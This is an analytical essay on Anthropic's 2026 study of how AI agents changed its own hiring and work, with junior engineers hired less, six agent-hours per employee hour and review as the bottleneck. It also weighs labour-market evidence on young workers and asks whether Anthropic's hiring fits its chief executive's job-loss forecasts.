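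Clark said that Anthropic was hiring more people with a lot of experience. The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, but he didn't say that the company had stopped hiring juniors. He did expect the same change to hit the wider economy hard.

The interviewers' scorecards support part of Clark's explanation. Wilmers and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find which abilities interviewers mentioned in assessments of several thousand people hired since 2024. Over time, interviewers put more emphasis on autonomy and judgment relative to technical execution and expertise in a particular technical field. Part of that shift may reflect a change in whom they were interviewing, since an interviewer is more likely to discuss judgment when the candidate has 15 years of experience.

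Anthropic now wants engineers with more experience but cares less about their expertise. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) suggests an explanation. Agents can now do the well-defined tasks that junior engineers usually carry out, but companies don't yet trust agents to exercise a senior engineer's judgment or to work as independently as one. Claude can supply a lot of knowledge about a programming language or a database, so experience is valuable mainly for what it teaches an engineer about choosing and checking work.

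In August 2025, a security engineer gave an example of this to Anthropic (2025) for an earlier study of its staff, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", the sort of thing a very talented junior might suggest, and only somebody with experience would have recognized the problem. The study also quoted a senior engineer as saying that AI was making juniors more productive and bolder in what they took on. Five months later, some teams were asking whether they needed as many juniors. AI can make juniors more productive and still reduce the need for them, because it can also help senior engineers do juniors' tasks themselves.

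### Six hours of agent work for every employee hour

In August 2026, agents worked six hours for every hour that Anthropic's employees worked. In its research departments the ratio was 19 to one.

To calculate this, Wilmers and colleagues added up the running time of agents in sessions that employees had started and directed, including any subagents, which are extra agents that the first one starts to handle parts of a task. For human hours, they multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week. If people at Anthropic work 50 hours a week, the ratio falls from 6 to 4.8. The agents' total leaves out waits of more than 30 minutes, but if it includes shorter ones, the agents were idle for some of those six hours.

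At six to one, the average employee accounts for 240 hours of agent work a week. In research, the average is 760 hours, equivalent to more than four agents running without a break. These totals can exceed the 168 hours in a week because agents work in parallel. Three agents that each run for an hour count as three hours, as the Chinese technology site ifanr explained. Six times the hours does not mean six times the output, because an agent might finish a person's day of work in ten minutes or spend all night on something a person would have solved in ten minutes.

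News accounts disagree about when agents' hours first exceeded employees' hours. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives March 2026, while Bot Mutiny, following the Guardian, gives May. The accounts probably counted different agents. According to Wallstreetcn, the March date includes both agents that run on their own and agents that employees direct, whereas the August ratio of six to one includes only the second group. That group alone may have passed employees' hours in May, though neither account says so. Counting every agent would raise the August ratio above six to one.

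A year earlier, employees relied on Claude much less. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. They used Claude in 59% of their work on average, but they usually worked alongside it and checked its work. Claude Code typically completed about 20 actions before a person had to step in, compared with about 10 six months earlier.

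### How much more do engineers produce?

Commits per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level. Wilmers and colleagues set that month's output at 100 and drew a smoothed curve through later figures, so a single unusual week could not explain the rise. They did the same for data scientists' queries, lawyers' contracts, sales deals, recruiters' hires and the invoices that accounting staff process.

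All of these can rise for reasons other than AI. A salesperson closes more deals when demand for the product is high, and a recruiter fills more jobs when the company wants to triple in size. The number of commits engineers make depends less on that kind of growth, but it can also rise if they split their work into smaller changes. The study acknowledged that more code doesn't necessarily mean "better code or business impact".

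To separate the effect of AI from other influences, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who did not. They counted an engineer as an adopter from the first month with at least five agent sessions. They then estimated how much output changed after adoption, using a regression with two-way fixed effects, which accounts for each engineer's usual output and for changes across the whole group in the same month.

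Suppose an engineer added 1,000 lines of code a month before adopting agents and 3,000 afterward, while engineers without agents went from 1,000 to 1,500 over the same period, perhaps because of an upcoming launch. Subtracting the second increase from the first would attribute 1,500 extra lines a month to agents instead of 2,000. Because the comparison uses changes in output, an engineer who had always written a lot of code wouldn't count as evidence that agents work.

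Adopters later added much more code. The comparison can't prove that agents caused all of the increase, because engineers chose when to adopt them, a limitation acknowledged in the study. If a manager asks an engineer to build a new product in May, the engineer might start using agents that month because there is so much to write. The engineer's output would have risen anyway, but the method would attribute the whole rise to agents. An engineer moving into a job with little coding has less reason to adopt agents, which would also exaggerate the effect.

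The 74 engineers who didn't adopt agents are also an unusual group. Anthropic urges its staff to use Claude for everything, so engineers who ran fewer than five sessions a month may do work that agents can't help with much. If so, their output is a poor guide to what the other 192 would have produced without agents. Ruling this out would require something like randomly assigned access, and Anthropic is unlikely to keep its best tools from half its engineers for an experiment.

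Wilmers and colleagues also checked whether the additional code was worse. They compared code written by agents with code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same directory (a folder of related files), so that differences between careful and careless engineers, or between old and new parts of the code base, would not distort the comparison. They measured how much of the code was deleted within 90 days, how much was removed in bug fixes, and how often engineers reversed a change entirely. They also looked for signs of shortcuts, such as notes to fix something later. They found no difference in how often engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds of code.

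That is encouraging, but engineers decide which tasks to give to Claude. In the 2025 study, they said they delegated work that was easy to check or where quality mattered less, and kept most design decisions. If they still divide work this way, the agents' code matched human code while the agents were doing easier tasks. Some bugs also take longer than 90 days to surface, so engineers wouldn't have known to remove them by then.

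This result and Chen and Stratton's finding that reviewers at other companies sent back a larger share of changes after firms adopted agents can both be true. Reviewers send changes back before the company accepts them, while Anthropic measured what happened to code afterward. Agents could produce more faulty drafts without lowering the quality of the final code, as long as reviewers spend the extra time to catch the faults.

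### Waiting for people

At Anthropic, too, human attention has become "the bottleneck for agent output", according to the study. In sessions that employees direct, agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person to respond.

Dylan Baker, a research engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told the Guardian that this was "such a strange way to put it". Hochstein objected more specifically that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The 80% figure is weak evidence of a problem. An agent waiting for an answer uses very little computing power, so leaving it idle costs much less than leaving an employee idle. The company loses something only if the agent would have done valuable work in that time.

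The amount Claude writes is a better sign of the bottleneck. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long it would take an employee to read a week of Claude's output, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups of departments.

| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
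| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

To read everything, an engineer or researcher would have to read about 6.4 million words a week, which is impossible even without sleep. They don't need to, since much of it is presumably intermediate work that an agent later replaces. But code takes longer to read than ordinary prose, and engineers are responsible for what they merge, so they have to decide what to read closely and leave the rest to automatic tests or other agents.

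Agents don't make that decision easy. One engineer compared them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this to a paper by Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues, who argued more than 20 years ago that automated systems need some model of what the people around them are doing and intend to do. Without one, an agent can't tell whether its question is worth interrupting someone for.

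Some engineers have handed part of this problem to more agents. One set up an assistant to sort through the requests from all the other agents, and another gave a team of agents a performance review that covered how they communicated. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", a term that also covers writing reusable instructions for Claude, planning or reviewing other agents' work, and building dashboards to monitor them.

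Meta-work (managing agents) rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions in a year, and reached 29% in the infrastructure department. Quiroz-Gutierrez correctly describes the 22% as a share of sessions, while Bot Mutiny reported it as a share of employees' time. An automatic classifier labeled a sample of 2,000 chats as either meta-work or the work itself, based on one-line summaries. Sessions can last from a minute to a day, and employees also do things outside them, so the share of time could be quite different.

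Staff have described a similar change. In the April survey, an open question asked how AI had changed people's daily work, and 20% of the answers described a move from doing the work to managing Claudes. Token Runner notes that this is 20% of the answers, not of the staff.

Calendars show that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Rapid growth and the hiring of more non-technical staff explain part of the increase, but meeting time rose 16% even among technical employees who don't manage anyone. Wilmers and colleagues think engineers now do more strategic work, which takes more discussion.

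Some people have changed jobs within the company. A product design team used to write short texts for Anthropic's website, such as the greetings users see when they open Claude. In the spring it started using AI to write them and moved on to writing prompts and tests for Claude. Employees who had been at Anthropic for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month of 2026 than in a given month of 2025.

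The company also employs more engineers than it used to for each product manager, the person who decides what a product should do, and the ratio is now 17 to one. That surprised Hochstein, who would have expected faster coding to increase the need for new product ideas. Anthropic's engineers may now make more product decisions themselves, which would fit the emphasis on judgment in hiring. Non-technical staff as a whole grew from 39% to 44% of the company. Hochstein wrote that the percentage of non-engineers was falling, but the ratio isn't evidence of that because product managers are a small group.

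### Where will the next senior engineers come from?

Baker called it "shortsighted" to give software development to AI while hiring fewer people at entry level. Hochstein expanded on this argument, saying that senior engineers start out as juniors, so if the whole industry stops hiring juniors, it will eventually run out of senior engineers.

Anthropic has little reason to prevent this on its own. It can hire people whom Google or Meta trained, and a junior it trains may leave for a competitor. Each company can save money by leaving the training to others, even if all of them would be better off with more trained engineers. The shortage would take years to appear, and it would do less damage if AI could do much of a senior engineer's job by then. But a company that relies on this risks a shortage if AI progresses more slowly.

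The juniors Anthropic does hire may also learn less from their colleagues. In the 2025 study, employees said they now went first to Claude with questions they used to ask coworkers. One was sad that junior people came with questions less often. Others worried about losing the skills they needed to judge Claude's code, because it is harder to take the time to learn something when output is so easy to produce.

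Wilmers and colleagues wrote that Anthropic gives its staff shares in the company, tracks which jobs are at risk, and tries to move people into new roles. They conceded that none of these measures directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring, since protections for existing employees "will not benefit those not hired to begin with". They also called for government policy on retraining and income support.

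That gap may matter at other employers too. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), a follow-up study in November, drew on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but reduced hiring.

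## Is the same happening to software jobs elsewhere?

Few employers are hiring engineers the way Anthropic is. American job postings for software developers have recovered a little since early 2025, but in June 2026 they were still more than a quarter below their pre-pandemic level. Anthropic's shift away from juniors, however, seems to be part of a wider trend. Several studies found that young people are having more trouble getting jobs where AI can do much of the work, though economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

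### An unusual employer

Anthropic has two reasons to hire that most companies lack. Its sales are growing extremely fast, and better automation brings it customers as well as saving labor. Suppose an insurer wants 10% more software than last year, and AI makes its engineers 1.56 times as productive, as in the earlier example of handing over 90% of coding. The insurer could then manage with about 30% fewer engineers.

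Anthropic can also pay for the most experienced people, which not every company can do at once. If it hires a senior engineer from Google, Google has one fewer. Its staff of about 5,300 is tiny compared with the country's millions of programmers, so it could keep hiring for years without a visible effect on national figures. OpenAI is unusual in many of the same ways.

Hiring patterns are different at companies that only use AI. For example, the large firms in Raymond and Dillon's study hired fewer technical staff after they bought Copilot.

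### Job postings for developers

The job site Indeed publishes a daily index of American software development postings, set at 100 on 1 February 2020. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low* (2025) described the boom that followed. FRED, a Federal Reserve database, gives recent values in its series *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*.

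| Date | Software development postings |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2020 | 100 |
| Peak in 2022 | Over 200 |
| 7 February 2025 | 66.0 |
| 1 May 2026 | 72.1 |
| June 2026 | 72.5 |

Postings therefore fell by at least two-thirds between the peak and February 2025, around the time Anthropic released Claude Code. Postings then rose by about 9% over the next 15 months, while coding agents spread. This timing makes it hard to blame agents for the fall, although postings might have recovered faster without agents. Engineering vacancies at Anthropic rose 170% in roughly the same period, by GrepJob's count.

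The recovery looks stronger when measured from a later date. Fortune (2026) reported that software postings on Indeed rose 14% in the year to April 2026, which implies that the index had fallen to about 63 the previous spring. Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, said demand was growing most in the sectors most exposed to AI. Over 47% of the software postings now mention AI, and Fortune took this as a sign that the growth was in jobs for developers who know how to use it. But an employer can mention AI in an advertisement it would have posted anyway, so the 47% doesn't show that AI created those jobs.

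Postings for other technical jobs were still declining in late 2025. CIO Dive reported that postings in data and analytics were down 13% in a year, and postings for IT systems jobs were down more than 9%.

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research arm, total American job postings in June 2026 were about the same as before the pandemic, so the 27.5% shortfall in software postings does not just reflect a weak economy. Software's share of all postings has been rising in most of the large, developed economies the lab analyzes, except Germany and France.

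### The boom of 2022 and its end

Two things unrelated to AI hurt software hiring in 2022. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, when people worked, shopped and entertained themselves online, and many ended up with more staff than they needed. In March 2022, the Federal Reserve also began raising interest rates. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and investors less patient, which is bad for companies that pay engineers now to build products that may earn money in five years.

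ChatGPT came out in November 2022, eight months after the first interest rate increase. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarizes a study by Iscenko and Curto Millet, who found that postings for occupations highly exposed to AI had started to fall before ChatGPT's release, around the time rates began to rise. They also found that many of these occupations are in sectors sensitive to interest rates, such as information, finance and professional services.

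The Globe and Mail wrote that Amazon had similarly described its cuts as a reversal of excessive hiring during the pandemic. Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, also blamed overstaffing for part of the slowdown in technology hiring, according to CIO Dive.

A change in American tax law may have contributed too. From 2022, companies could no longer deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. A company with $10 million in revenue and $10 million in engineers' salaries could therefore owe tax even though it had made no profit.

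These explanations fit the start of the decline well but are less convincing for 2026, because rates have since come down and companies have had four years to shed extra staff. AI could be one reason postings remain so far below their old level. Another could be that early 2020 was an unusually good time to be a developer.

### How exposed are programmers?

Economists usually look for AI's effects on employment by comparing jobs that AI could change a lot with jobs it could hardly change. In March 2026 Anthropic published a study by two of its economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory. The study introduced a measure called observed exposure, which combines what AI could do in theory with what people use Claude for at work.

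A task counts toward observed exposure if a language model, sometimes with extra software, could help people do it at least twice as fast, and if enough people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does by itself get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. A job's score is the average over its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. For example, if Claude automates tasks that fill half of the week and assists with tasks that fill another fifth, the job scores 60%.

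Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure, at 75%. A task counts towards that figure once Claude's use for it passes a threshold, even if most programmers still do it by hand, so the figure doesn't mean Claude does three-quarters of their work. American statistics separate programmers, who mainly write and test code, from software developers, who do more of the design. Across all computing and mathematical jobs, observed exposure was 33%, compared with a theoretical 94%.

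Massenkoff and McCrory then used a monthly government survey of American households to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest exposure and the 30% with none, such as cooks, bartenders and lifeguards. The gap in unemployment had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The study could have detected a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a white-collar recession in which unemployment among the exposed workers doubled from 3% to 6%.

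Cooks are an odd comparison for programmers. The exposed workers earned 47% more on average and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. If restaurants and software companies laid people off at the same time for different reasons, the gap could stay the same while both groups lost jobs. Programmers are also a small part of the exposed group, so they could be doing much worse than its average.

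The study did find a possible effect on people aged 22 to 25. Each month, about 2% of them started a new job in an unexposed occupation, and that rate held steady. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point. On average since ChatGPT's release, their entry into exposed jobs was 14% lower than in 2022, relative to unexposed ones. This result was only just statistically significant, and there was no such decline among workers over 25. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to school.

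### A gap of 19%

Payroll records give a clearer picture of young workers than a household survey does. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a payroll processor, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time American employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could speed up.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. That left employment in the exposed groups 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110, starting from 100). Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the other groups. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

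Employment in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10% among workers aged 35 to 49. Young people fared worse mostly because employers had cut back on hiring them. The rate at which young people left exposed jobs, voluntarily or not, fell at least as much as in other jobs.

This resembles the shift away from juniors at Anthropic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge from textbooks than knowledge gained through practice. Jack Clark gives a similar explanation for why Anthropic now values intuition more. The decline was steepest in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it as an assistant.

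Base pay hardly differed between exposed and unexposed jobs. Young software developers were a slight exception, because their pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay for a while after ChatGPT's release. But their average pay would also rise if companies stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, even if nobody got a raise.

### Is AI the cause?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several alternative explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than exposure to AI. They do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The table shows how far employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell behind that in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

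| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9 |
| All three | 8 |

Interest rates made almost no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office work.

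Adjusting for education halved the gap and left it only marginally significant. With all three adjustments, it was not significant. This may be because the job market turned against graduates for a reason other than AI, such as the damage the pandemic did to their education. Or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study was meant to detect.

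The end of the pandemic boom explains part of the swing. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it then fell about 30. The first 13 points of that drop reversed the earlier gain, but the other 17 took these jobs below where they had been in 2018 and 2019. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

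The result barely changed when the study left out computer occupations, and was only slightly smaller when it left out technology firms. This is good evidence that a slump in technology doesn't fully explain what happened to young office workers. But a test that leaves out software developers can't show why companies hire fewer of them. Interest rates, overstaffing and the tax change could all matter more in software than elsewhere.

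Remote work is a more contested explanation. A company may hesitate to hire beginners if nobody is in the office to train them. Human Resources Director's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs* reports that Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries, and found that AI's apparent effect on junior hiring largely disappears once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results differ mainly because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings instead.

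A bigger worry is that the gap is much smaller in the government's American Community Survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed jobs fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the survey, and the second figure is compatible with no gap. ADP's sample has too many large firms and few very small ones, so it could miss young people who found work at startups. In *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the discrepancy is mostly in education, health care and public administration. Relatively few software developers work in those fields, so the payroll figures may be more reliable for young developers than for young workers in general.

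### France and Canada

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, October 2026), a post for the Banque de France, found that since late 2022 young people's permanent hires had fallen more in the occupations most exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI heavily and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year among people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reported a 28% fall in junior hiring in office jobs and linked it to remote work, arguing that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. If that is right, the effects of AI and remote work will be hard to separate in any country.

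The evidence from Canada is more mixed. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 study by Mehdi and Frenette for Statistics Canada, found that employment had generally grown since ChatGPT's release, whether or not an occupation was exposed to AI. The study could not establish whether recent trends reflected AI, the aftermath of the pandemic, rapid population changes or trade tensions with the United States.

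MoneySense summarized a November Statistics Canada study in its headline, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general shortage of jobs for young people would produce that pattern.

The Bank of Canada found more reason for concern. Unemployed people in highly exposed occupations had become less likely to find work than those in less exposed ones, though the two groups still lost or left jobs at about the same rate. The Logic reported that the gap in job-finding rates between the most and least exposed workers had grown from 2.2 percentage points in 2015–2019 to 13.9 points in 2025. The bank's researchers cautioned that AI might not be the only cause. Their baseline ends in 2019, so some of the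 change could have come before ChatGPT was released.

### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Announced layoffs get more attention than hiring that never happens. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives a total of 75,321 announced cuts for November, up 71% from October.

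Employers attributed 28% of November's job cuts to AI, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from a Chinese financial site, puts the number at 20,992, more than 16 times as many as in October. AI's share of the October total was therefore about 3%. A few large companies can move the monthly figure that much, so the total for the year is a better guide.

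From January to November, employers blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. AI's share of all announced cuts rose from about 5% in 2025 to 21%, partly because employers announced 41% fewer cuts overall. If the total had stayed the same, AI's share would have been about 12%.

These figures cover plans, some of which will take years to carry out. Procter & Gamble intends to use automation to cut its product supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030, according to CFi.CN, though that cut is mostly not aimed at software engineers. Earlier in the year, the technology companies Block, Snap and Atlassian announced large layoffs and attributed them to AI. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said the companies citing AI in November also included insurers and makers of consumer products.

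An employer's stated reason for job cuts may not be the real one. Investors will probably prefer a chief executive who says AI has made the company more efficient to one who admits to hiring too many people. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported in October that Challenger's firm and Lightcast, which analyzes job postings, want employers who cite AI to name the work it changes.

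### McCrory's essay and Amodei's warnings

In July 2026 McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X that drew together 18 months of the company's research. He wrote that so far "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". Lichtenberg reported that unemployment was 4.2% in June, that there were about as many vacancies as unemployed people, and that the share of people of prime working age with a job was near its highest in decades. McCrory had also updated the comparison from March and still found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude often automates.

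His explanation was that AI remains "stubbornly jagged": very good at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. People still have to direct it and catch its mistakes, and those who know more about a subject get better results. This is far from Amodei's warning that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% by 2030. Lichtenberg argued that if AI were already replacing entry-level consultants, lawyers and financial analysts at the pace Amodei has described, unemployment among exposed workers should have started to diverge.

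That is a fair test for people who already have jobs, but it can miss those who never get one. The household survey sorts unemployed people by their previous occupation, and a graduate looking for a first programming job doesn't have one. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young people in highly exposed jobs had softened over the past year. Weak hiring with few layoffs would fit the first stage of the scenario in Axios, but it would also fit an ordinary hiring slump.

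McCrory also wrote that standard economic models would allow for explosive growth if AI began to automate innovation itself, though he did not expect this soon. Two months later, Amodei wrote that AI was already speeding up its own development. The two may disagree more about how fast the models will improve than about economics.

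## Does the hiring show that Anthropic does not believe its own forecasts?

The hiring probably does not show that Anthropic disbelieves its own forecasts. An experienced engineer can earn back a year's pay within the year, so a company could hire hundreds of them while expecting AI to do their jobs soon afterward. A staff survey from August 2026 is better evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. Most respondents expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030.

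### The charge

Critics doubt that Anthropic believes its own forecasts, because what people spend money on is often a better guide to their beliefs than what they say. Anthropic's chief executive predicts that AI will soon do an engineer's whole job, yet the company competes with Google and Meta to hire engineers at up to $405,000 a year.

Critics can also point to a financial motive. If AI can replace an engineer who costs $400,000, customers should pay a lot for it, and investors should pay a lot for the company that makes it. Outlook Business wrote in June 2026 that Amodei's comments had become more frequent as Anthropic's stock market listing approached, and that for the people selling AI, fear is "part of the business model". A Times of India article, which TelecomLive reposted, referred in its headline to the "$900 billion reason" that Amodei keeps talking about lost jobs. The figure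 is presumably Anthropic's valuation.

Outlook Business made a similar argument about Elon Musk, who said AI could already do at least half of white-collar jobs while his AI company, xAI, had over 5,000 employees. The argument works better against Musk because he was talking about current AI, whereas hiring an engineer today doesn't conflict with a forecast about next year. The magazine also quoted Amodei as saying he no longer writes any code himself, but at Davos he had been describing engineers at Anthropic.

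The charge conflates whether Amodei believes his forecasts with whether he gains from making them and whether they are true. A drug company's chief executive can sincerely believe in a new drug, get rich by promoting it, and still be wrong about it. Redwood Research, for example, criticized the accuracy of Amodei's loose percentages, but a sincere person can be careless with numbers.

### An engineer for twelve months

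Suppose Anthropic is certain that AI will do an engineer's whole job twelve months from now. Hiring an engineer today for $1 million ($405,000 in base salary and $595,000 in shares) is still worthwhile if the engineer adds more than that in value within the year. An engineer who needs three months to learn the company's systems would have to add an average of about $111,000 in each of the remaining nine months.

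That condition is hard to meet for most companies but probably not for Anthropic. Its average employee costs about $1.28 million a year, so 100 of them cost $128 million. With about 5,300 employees and $6.6 million in revenue for each, it takes in roughly $35 billion a year. If 100 additional engineers raised that by 1%, or $350 million, Anthropic would come out ahead as long as it kept more than 37% of the increase after paying for computing.

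Believing the forecast could even be a reason to hire faster. If the company with the best models next year will gain a lasting lead, an engineer's work is worth more now than it will be later. This reasoning doesn't apply to the man with the kitchen, because a kitchen takes many years to pay for itself.

Whether Anthropic hires beginners is a better test of whether it believes its forecasts. Suppose a senior engineer costs $1 million and adds $1.5 million in value each year. A junior engineer costs $300,000 a year and adds $150,000 in the first year, $300,000 in the second, $500,000 in the third and $700,000 in the fourth.

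| AI takes over the job after | Total gain from hiring the senior | Total gain from hiring the junior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $500,000 | –$150,000 |
| 2 years | $1,000,000 | –$150,000 |
| 3 years | $1,500,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 years | $2,000,000 | $450,000 |

The senior is worth hiring in every row, so hiring one doesn't show when the company expects AI to take over. The junior is worth hiring only if the company expects to need people for at least three years. If Anthropic were slowly training many juniors, or guaranteeing engineers their jobs for five years, that would be evidence that it doesn't believe its chief executive.

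Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, with juniors falling to 9% of its technical hires. This is consistent with Anthropic believing its forecasts but doesn't prove it, because a company that had only noticed that Claude can already do much of a junior's work would do the same.

Anthropic does pay for one large program for beginners. According to ifanr, Claude Corps, which the company announced in June 2026, will train 1,000 people at the start of their careers and place them at American nonprofits for a year. They get a salary, a mentor and about five hours a week for further study. The education organization CodePath employs them, so the program doesn't commit Anthropic to employing any junior engineers.

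American technology companies usually hand over an employee's shares in stages over about four years, which makes the share grants look more like a long commitment. But employees who leave or lose their jobs normally forfeit the shares they haven't yet received. If Anthropic's grants work this way, they give engineers a reason to stay but don't oblige the company to keep them.

Paying employees in shares could count slightly against the view that Anthropic believes its own forecasts, because a company that expected its shares to become far more valuable than investors realized would rather pay in cash. Anthropic relies increasingly on shares, but it also needs cash for computing and has to match rivals that offer shares, so this is weak evidence.

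### What the staff expect

Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) on 16 October 2026, the same day as its employment study. The paper compares survey answers from 1,334 Anthropic employees and 10,980 American adults. On average, staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while Americans with jobs expected it to be able to do 28% of theirs. Over half of the staff put the figure at 80% or more, compared with 5% of American workers.

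According to PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, the question asked respondents what percentage of their working hours AI could do by 2030. Sacher and colleagues likewise describe what AI will "be able to do" of people's "current work". An engineer could therefore answer 75% and still expect to have a job in 2030, doing work that takes up little of the week now.

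Some accounts missed this distinction. The Chinese site ITHome, relaying a Business Insider report, wrote that staff generally believe AI will replace most of their work. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) used "take over" to describe AI's effect on 75% of it. ifanr made a different mistake. It treated 28%, the average share of work, as a share of people, and wrote that only 28% of American workers agreed with the staff.

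If AI did 75% of the work, an engineer could be up to four times as productive. But Anthropic's revenue grew about fourteenfold in a single year, so its staff can say they believe the forecasts and keep interviewing candidates without contradicting themselves.

The survey's question about unemployment is closer to Amodei's best-known warning. ITHome reports that most staff expected American unemployment, then 4.2%, to be above 12% in 2030. Most American workers expected about 8% or lower. Amodei's range was 10% to 20% by May 2030, so most of the staff who answered expected a rate in that range or higher.

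Employees answering an internal poll have less reason to exaggerate than a chief executive on stage. But they own shares, and people who expect rapid AI progress are more likely to join an AI company. Only about a quarter of the staff answered, and the most enthusiastic may have been the most likely to respond. Anthropic also published the results shortly before filing to go public, so the suspicion about its employment study applies to the survey as well.

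Even so, the survey makes it harder to believe that Amodei is insincere. He would have to privately doubt something that most of these employees, who use the technology every day, seem to accept.

Part of the gap between the two groups comes from their jobs. A roofer who answers 5% and a programmer who answers 75% may agree about what AI will be able to do. The public's average also leaves out people who chose "don't know", an option the staff didn't have. According to PyTorchKR, 12% to 21% of the public chose it, depending on the question.

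But the groups also disagreed about a question unrelated to their own jobs. Among staff, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's staff seem to differ from the public mainly in how fast they think AI will improve, and much less in how they think the job market works.

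### Do the warnings help Anthropic?

The timing of Amodei's warnings fits the marketing explanation less well than Outlook Business suggested. He gave his most alarming figures in May 2025, 17 months before Anthropic filed to go public. In May 2026, much closer to the filing, he was talking about the Jevons paradox. In September, six weeks before the filing, he argued that the whole industry should slow down, an unusual message for prospective investors in a fast-growing AI company. He may well have spoken about jobs more often in 2026, but journalists also interview chief executives more often as their companies grow.

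The warnings also carry risks for Anthropic. In its Public Record survey, Anthropic found that Americans of all political leanings want AI's benefits, fear the disruption, and want AI companies to be accountable. A chief executive who tells them that his product may take their jobs gives them a reason to support regulation and taxes.

Amodei has asked governments to act. According to Lichtenberg, his proposals in June included wage insurance and universal basic income. When workers lose a job and have to take a worse-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. These measures would cost Anthropic little if taxpayers in general funded them, but much more if AI companies had to.

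McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, has suggested a "token tax", which would cost the company more directly. 赵's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* reports that he discussed it at Harvard in September 2026. AI companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes, so this would be a tax on Anthropic's own product. McCrory compared it to taxes on carbon and tobacco and saw it as a way to discourage excessive automation. But it was an economist's idea in a public discussion, and Anthropic's competitors would have to pay the tax too.

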